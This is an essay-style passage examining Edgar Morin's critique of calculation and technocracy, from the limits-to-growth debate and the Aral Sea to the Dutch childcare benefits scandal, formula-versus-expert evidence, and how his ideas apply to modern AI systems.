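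The model could do this because it connected things that specialists usually studied separately. Morin distinguished a "little" ecology, which deals with local pollution by technical means, from a "big" ecology, which needs a global point of view. The Meadows team took that global view using numbers. Critics of the model could also say which assumption they rejected and what would follow from a different one, which they cannot do with Morin's own principles.

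A defender of Morin could reply that oil and pollution are quantities, so the report only proves that calculation can reveal quantities people had ignored. That is true, but it concedes a lot, because the figures changed how Morin thought about the good life, which is a qualitative subject. Calculation can blind people when they stop asking what the figures leave out, but it can also make them face what they would rather ignore.

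### What should grow and what should shrink

Morin's remedy follows from his preference for quality over quantity. Vievard (2010), in *Le concept de civilisation, une clé essentielle pour comprendre la modernité*, quotes him as saying that the ultimate aim of a politics of civilisation is *bien-vivre*, living well, and not material well-being alone. Morin told the members of parliament that politics could at most create conditions in which people are less unhappy and can find their own way.

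Morin proposed "houses of solidarity" in large cities, which would bring charities together under one roof and keep volunteers and professionals on call for people whose urgent distress was not a matter for the ambulance service or the police. He also wanted a civic service devoted to solidarity. To improve the quality of life, he recommended small farms, durable goods and pedestrian town centres, citing Tübingen and Freiburg. He thought people would accept environmental measures more readily if politicians presented them as improvements in the quality of life instead of sacrifices.

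Morin called the choice between economic growth and "degrowth" a little simplistic. He wanted to examine which sectors should keep growing and which should shrink, and regretted that the Grenelle de l'environnement, the government's environmental consultation that autumn, would not do so. When Philippe Tourtelier, a member of the group, suggested that "development" already included quality, Morin replied that the word's core meaning in ordinary use is still economic. Chile under Pinochet had developed in that sense while sinking into political and human underdevelopment.

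Morin's best examples came from water and wine. Industrial farming had polluted the groundwater that supplied Vienna, and the city first thought of building an expensive treatment plant. The Greens on the council suggested setting up small organic farms on the outskirts instead. The city did so, and Morin said the water was pure again after two or three years. In Languedoc and Roussillon, many growers had switched from mediocre wine to good wine and won export markets, so improving quality was compatible with expansion.

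Both stories are attractive, and both depend on numbers. Somebody had to measure the pollution to know that Vienna's water was bad and, later, that it had recovered. Somebody also compared costs, since the price of the treatment plant was part of the reason for looking further. The growers could see from their sales that better wine paid. Morin admires the people in these stories for asking a wider question before they calculated, as the Greens did when they asked why the water was dirty while the engineers were asking how to clean it.

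The examples are also easy ones because nearly everybody gained, whereas shrinking a sector usually puts some people out of work. Serge Poignant, another member, asked how farmers would feed a growing world population without intensive methods, and Morin answered that corruption and political conditions kept food from the hungry. That may explain much of present hunger, but it does not show that farmers could feed the world after a large retreat from industrial agriculture. Finding out would require figures for yields, areas of land and diets. A government that wants to decide sector by sector probably needs more calculation than one that simply aims at growth, because it has to know what each sector uses, whom it employs and what would replace it.

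### Sarkozy and the measurement of well-being

At the end of 2007 Nicolas Sarkozy, who had become president of France that May, took up the phrase "politique de civilisation". Within days *Le Monde*'s readers were asking Morin what he thought of it. Morin said that he did not know Henri Guaino, the president's speechwriter, but knew that Guaino had found the phrase in Morin's writings. He refused to guess at Sarkozy's intentions. He said that either the words would have no consequences or they marked a deep conversion (the Spanish text has "conversation", presumably a slip), in which case he was ready to acknowledge it.

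Morin was less enthusiastic about what Sarkozy had done so far. He agreed with a reader that the new ministry of immigration and national identity and the DNA tests for immigrants did not fit his idea at all. He rejected the president's speech in Dakar as a view of Africa entirely from outside. When asked for something positive, he mentioned the appointment of ministers from immigrant families. When a reader pointed out that voters had just chosen growth at any price, he replied that a politics of civilisation must not be "hypnotised" by growth and should seek better rather than more. The slogan is admittedly rather loose, since a president can borrow it without changing his economic policy.

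One initiative did come close to Morin's complaint. Early in 2008 Sarkozy asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the measurement of economic performance and social progress. In 2009 the commission recommended that statisticians shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being. They should look at household income and its distribution, health, education, work and leisure, political voice, social ties, the environment and insecurity, and ask people how they judge their own lives. The commission preferred a range of indicators to a single replacement for gross domestic product.

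This answers a good part of Morin's argument. A government with such statistics has less excuse for mistaking growth for well-being, and it can find out that loneliness is rising in a town where incomes are rising too. Using a range of indicators also keeps disagreements visible. If health improves while social ties weaken, no formula settles whether the town is better off, so its citizens have to argue about it. A single index would have hidden that disagreement in the weights its designers gave to health and friendship.

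Officials can still make the old mistake with better indicators. Suppose a city decides to reduce loneliness and counts the visits its staff make to elderly residents. The number will rise fastest if the visits are short. After a year the figure may be excellent, even though many residents have only seen a stranger for four minutes. The figure was useful for finding out who had no visitors, but it became harmful when officials began to treat it as the goal. Morin's rule for science was that a simplification does no harm to people who remember that they have simplified, and it applies here too. By that standard the commission did not repeat the error he described, although the officials who use its indicators easily could.

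## From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

Technocracy is government in which specialised experts and their methods set both the questions and the answers. Morin worried about what happens when many experts each handle a piece of a problem and nobody handles the whole. He did not object to expert advice as such, and during the Covid-19 epidemic he called it more than legitimate for a government to enlist scientists.

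In *Les sept savoirs nécessaires à l'éducation du futur*, written for UNESCO in 1999, Morin argued that dividing expertise also weakens responsibility. People trained in closed disciplines lose the habit of putting what they know in context, and each feels responsible only for a specialised task. In an irrigation scheme, for instance, an engineer answers for the canal, an agronomist for the harvest and an accountant for the budget. They may all do their jobs well while the lake downstream dries up. Specialisation doesn't always blur responsibility, since everyone in an operating theatre knows who answers for the anaesthetic, but it can when a consequence falls outside everyone's task.

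### Cotton and the Aral Sea

Morin's most dramatic example is the Soviet Union's diversion, from the 1960s, of the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, then the world's fourth-largest lake. Planners wanted the water to grow cotton in Central Asia. Farm workers irrigated treeless fields even in the hottest hours of the day. Salt rose to the surface and spoiled the soil, groundwater evaporated, and by 2007 the sea had lost about nine tenths of its area. Morin sarcastically calls such projects the masterpieces of "techno-bureaucratic" rationality.

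The drying of the Aral Sea is a good example of a plan that destroyed more than its planners accounted for, but a poor example of blindness. In 1964 Aleksandr Asarin, an engineer at the Soviet Hydroproject Institute, pointed out that the lake was doomed. The planners seem to have underestimated the salt and dust that the wind would later carry off the dry bed, but they knew the lake would dry up and chose to grow cotton anyway.

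Morin himself offers a better explanation. He says such damage was worse in the USSR than in the West because Soviet technocrats didn't have to face the reactions of citizens. Fishermen on the Aral could see the shore retreating but had no way to make a minister care. Morin didn't think the fault was unique to communists. After 1991, he says, the new states called in liberal experts from the West, who ignored a market's need for institutions, laws and rules, and caused new disasters.

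His remarks on the Green Revolution, the campaign to raise harvests in poor countries, are more balanced. He grants that it greatly increased food supplies and prevented shortages. But its promoters planted the single most productive variety over huge areas, so a disease that this variety could not resist could wipe out a whole harvest. The experts noticed that their plan was too narrow and restored some genetic variety.

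### The ecology of action

These cases illustrate what Morin calls the ecology of action, the tendency of actions to have unintended results. Those results can also be good. General Franco tried to preserve his dictatorship by arranging for Juan Carlos to become king of Spain, but the king did much to lead the country to democracy.

Morin concludes that people should treat a decision as a wager and keep following what they have started so that they can correct or stop it. He mentions NASA, which blows up a rocket that leaves its course. A government applying this to irrigation would try it in one district, measure the salt in the soil for several years and keep the power to close the canal.

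He also borrows a list of unforeseen consequences from the economist Albert Hirschman. A reform may do more harm than good, change nothing, or endanger what earlier reforms achieved. Morin doesn't mention that Hirschman, in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), compiled these as the stock arguments against reform. The ecology of action can be misused in the same way, since anyone can say of any proposal that it might backfire. But leaving things alone might backfire too, so the principle is a better argument for acting cautiously than for making any particular choice.

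### Masks and ministries

In *Cette crise nous pousse à nous interroger sur notre mode de vie*, an interview by Nicolas Truong published in *Le Monde* in April 2020, Morin blamed France's lack of masks, tests and respirators during the epidemic partly on just-in-time supply, which had replaced stockpiling. He also blamed the commercialisation of hospitals and a way of thinking that separates what belongs together. He admitted that he had not foreseen a viral catastrophe.

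A stock of masks costs money every year and is useless in most years, so a manager responsible for this year's budget will be tempted to let it run down. Doing so is bad arithmetic as well as narrow thinking. Suppose the stock costs 20 million euros a year, and once in fifty years an epidemic would cause 5 billion euros of damage because there were no masks. The average loss would be 100 million euros a year, five times the cost of the stock, so an official who had included the epidemic in the calculation would have kept the masks.

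In June, Morin told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee that a bureaucratised state had issued almost unreadable recommendations and failed to concentrate on one objective (*Audition, en visioconférence, de M. Edgar Morin, philosophe et sociologue*, 2020). He proposed to "debureaucratise" it by opening up closed departments, loosening hierarchies that were too strict and giving the people at the top a sense of responsibility and solidarity, rather than by changing the number of posts. He wanted to tackle bureaucracy together with the economic policy that had weakened public services, whereas other people usually blamed either the state or the market.

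Jean-Louis Bourlanges, a member of the committee, said they agreed with Morin but that people who make public decisions find it very hard to know what to do, and he asked where to begin. His question exposes a tension in the proposal, because a state that concentrates on one objective in an emergency usually needs someone to give orders. Rigid rules also protect people, since a citizen can appeal against a rule more easily than against an official's sense of solidarity.

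Morin sometimes used the charge of technocracy too freely. In a July 2023 interview for *La Repubblica*, he called the French pension reform an error imposed by the "technobureaucracy" (Ginori, 2023). But Emmanuel Macron had campaigned for a higher retirement age in 2022 and won. Blaming the experts for the reform excuses the elected politician, which is the sort of diluted responsibility Morin complained about.

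### Knowledge for machines

Morin had connected all this with computers much earlier. In his 1984 talk on blind intelligence, given at a colloquium on Orwell, he warned of an unprecedented change. People were producing knowledge less and less for human minds to reflect on and discuss, and more and more for information systems to store and for "anonymous powers", above all states, to manipulate. He worried more about who would hold the records, and whether anyone would still think about them, than about what computers could do. He revised the talk for the 1990 book, so some of the wording may be later.

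In 1999 Morin recalled Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, in which artificial intelligences try to control human beings, and wrote that we were already submitting to AIs, implanted in our minds "in the form of technocratic thought". He was using AI as a metaphor for officials thinking about people in a way that suits machines.

To explain why it doesn't suit people, Morin used an idea of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. A machine is trivial if its output *y* depends only on its input *x*, so that *y = f(x)* and anyone who knows the input also knows the output. In a non-trivial machine the output also depends on an internal state *s*, so that *y = f(x, s)*, and each input may change that state. A lamp with a pull cord is a simple example, because the same pull turns it on or off depending on what the last pull did. A person's internal state includes a lifetime of memories, so a joke that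 amused a friend on Monday can offend her on Friday.

Morin counts human beings, businesses and societies as non-trivial. He admits that social life requires us to behave like trivial machines most of the time, and that others can largely predict what we will do, except in a crisis. He gives the examples of Joan of Arc, who heard voices and set off to find the king, and Gorbachev in the last years of the Soviet Union.

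The distinction limits prediction less than Morin suggests. The lamp is predictable to anyone who knows whether it is on. An insurer can estimate quite well how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Non-trivial behaviour is a problem mainly when an official treats an average as a fact about one person, or when circumstances change so much that past averages no longer hold.

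Morin also claimed that nobody can write an optimisation algorithm for human problems. He cited Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which he took to rule out deriving a collective interest from individual ones. But the theorem covers only rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking. No such rule can accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third and avoid making one person a dictator. A rule that takes account of how strongly people feel falls outside the theorem. A planner can therefore optimise, but she first has to decide whose gains count and how much. Morin also argued that the search for the best solution may exceed all available computing power. This is true of many problems, but an algorithm that merely improves on the present procedure may still be worth having.

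### Computation and thought

Although Morin criticizes calculating reason, he treats computation as something all living things do in the third volume of *La Méthode* (1986). He uses the word to mean the processing of signs and information, of which arithmetic is only one kind. Roggero (2018), in *La pensée complexe d’Edgar Morin*, slides for a talk on his former teacher's work, gives the example of a bacterium, which tells itself apart from what is not itself and processes information with reference to itself and for its own sake. In the *Introduction*, Morin describes a migratory warbler in a planetarium in Bremen. As the projected sky changed from that of Germany to that of Egypt, the bird followed the stars and settled under the sky of Luxor. Morin says it had "computed" its route.

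For Morin, human thought grows out of this computation in the brain, but language lets it examine what it is doing. Existing computers computed for the people who had built and programmed them. Unlike the bacterium, a computer has nothing at stake. Morin calls computation blind when nobody reflects on it. On this account it can't be blind in itself, since all thought depends on it.

### What Morin said about AI

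Morin rarely discusses artificial intelligence directly in his interviews and newspaper articles, and then only briefly. In April 2020 he attacked the transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, for predicting that man would become immortal and control everything through AI. He expected digital technology to keep spreading after the lockdown, with good and bad effects that he declined to discuss. In April 2023 he complained to Elola (2023) of the "robotisation of life", but he was talking about anonymous cities and timed work, not AI. That July, he told Ginori that information technology and AI were making a society of control and submission possible.

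Surveillance worried Morin most. In his January 2024 *Le Monde* column, *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée*, Morin (2024) wrote that authoritarian regimes were using computers to control populations and individuals, and were tending to form "societies of submission" that one could call neo-totalitarian. In an interview with Politique Internationale, apparently from the same year, he named smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition as the means of control. In an October 2024 article in *Le Nouvel Obs*, Morin (2024) counted AI among the undeniable advances of science and technology, but mocked a Californian technocratic elite for promising a perfect society regulated by AI.

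These remarks don't amount to a theory of algorithms, since Morin never examines how a particular system works. A government can watch its citizens through their phones without any confusion about parts and wholes, and his fear of surveillance is more about power than bad thinking. That fear goes back to the "anonymous powers" of 1984 and doesn't depend on the rest of his philosophy.

Others have extended Morin's critique to algorithms and AI. Roggero devotes one slide to "algorithmic governance", the use of scores, predictions or automated rules to steer public decisions. It follows slides on forms of barbarism and blind development, so he evidently disapproves, but the slide contains only a title and no argument. *¿Miseria cognitiva o avance tecnológico?* (Dueñas, 2026), published by the broadcaster teleSUR about five months after Morin's death, applies the term "blind intelligence" to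 AI itself. It describes AI as accumulating figures at great speed under the influence of a knowledge that calculates precisely and destroys the understanding of the whole. Morin used the term for the way people organise their knowledge, so anyone who applies it to a machine still has to show that the machine or its users make the same mistake.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known test of such a claim. The tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance and reclaimed it from those it suspected of fraud or error. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the officials received no explanation for high scores.

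Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still processing their compensation.

Morin's idea of diluted responsibility fits the case well. Members of parliament had demanded a hard line on fraud, officials enforced it, and the highest administrative court upheld their reading of the law until 2019. The model's designers only supplied a ranking. Each group could claim that another was responsible. The use of nationality also fits his critique, because it put families under suspicion for a trait that is no evidence of whether they paid their childminder.

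But blaming the algorithm for everything would be reductive. Some of the first families to draw attention to the affair came under suspicion because officials distrusted their childcare agency, which required no risk score. Much of the damage came from an all-or-nothing rule. If a mother received an allowance of 12,000 euros and couldn't prove that she had paid the last 600 euros of her own share, officials could demand the whole 12,000 back. The policy did the most harm where officials calculated too little, since a proportionate calculation would have let her keep most of the money.

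### When a formula beats an expert

Morin also has to reckon with a large body of evidence that simple formulas often judge people better than professionals do. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised the question in 1954. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing the two on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to success in training. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, although one would expect an interview to reveal the whole person.

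A likely reason is that people are inconsistent. A doctor may give a symptom great weight in the morning and little in the afternoon, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. More context helps only if the person judging knows how to use it.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied a case closer to government. Using records from New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, they trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court or commit another crime. In their simulation, decisions based on its predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. If this is right, thousands of people were suffering in jail because judges trusted their own impressions, and calculation brought that to light.

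Meehl himself described a case in which we should ignore a formula. Suppose it gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The example illustrates Morin's argument about context, but Meehl knew that experts tend to find too many such exceptions, which makes them less accurate.

The evidence for formulas is strongest where everyone agrees on what to predict and somebody reliably records the outcome. Benefit fraud meets neither condition very well. Investigators find fraud only among the people they investigate, so a model trained on their files may learn to predict whom they suspected rather than who committed fraud. An honest mistake on a form can also look much like a lie. We can't justify the Dutch model by the success of formulas in other fields, or discredit those formulas by its failure.

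### Does the critique still fit?

Morin aimed his critique at calculation with things already put into numbers. Current AI systems still compute with numbers, but they can handle ordinary language and a good deal of context. One could read a mother's letter explaining that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, and point out to an official that the law allows for this. AI has also proved major open theorems, which takes far more than arithmetic. Morin himself distinguished mathematics from mere calculation, so his followers can't easily dismiss these proofs as mere calculation.

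These systems are also not trivial machines, since the same question can get different answers, and what a user wrote ten minutes earlier can change the next reply. Dueñas's picture of a machine that only piles up figures is out of date. A follower of Morin could answer that the machine still has nothing at stake and does not compute for itself. That may be so, but the machine might still judge the mother's case no worse than a tired official would.

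The parts of the critique that survive are about the people who use the system, because somebody has to give it a goal. If the tax office asks it to recover as much money as possible, it will search the mother's letter for contradictions. If the office asks it to pay every family the right amount, the same system will also find families who received too little. Greater intelligence doesn't settle which goal the office should choose, and a more capable system will pursue a bad goal more effectively.

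Even a system that reads every letter will also miss a father who was too frightened to apply, because he has no file. Somebody has to go and look for him, or at least remember that the files don't cover everyone.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. A modern system can give the mother a fluent explanation, which the Dutch officials did not get from theirs, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the decision. Even if it is, she needs an official who can overturn the decision and who will face consequences if it was wrong. This matters more with a single system than with a thousand clerks, because the system can repeat one mistake in every office in the country. Clerks make different mistakes, so a family may have better luck with the next one.
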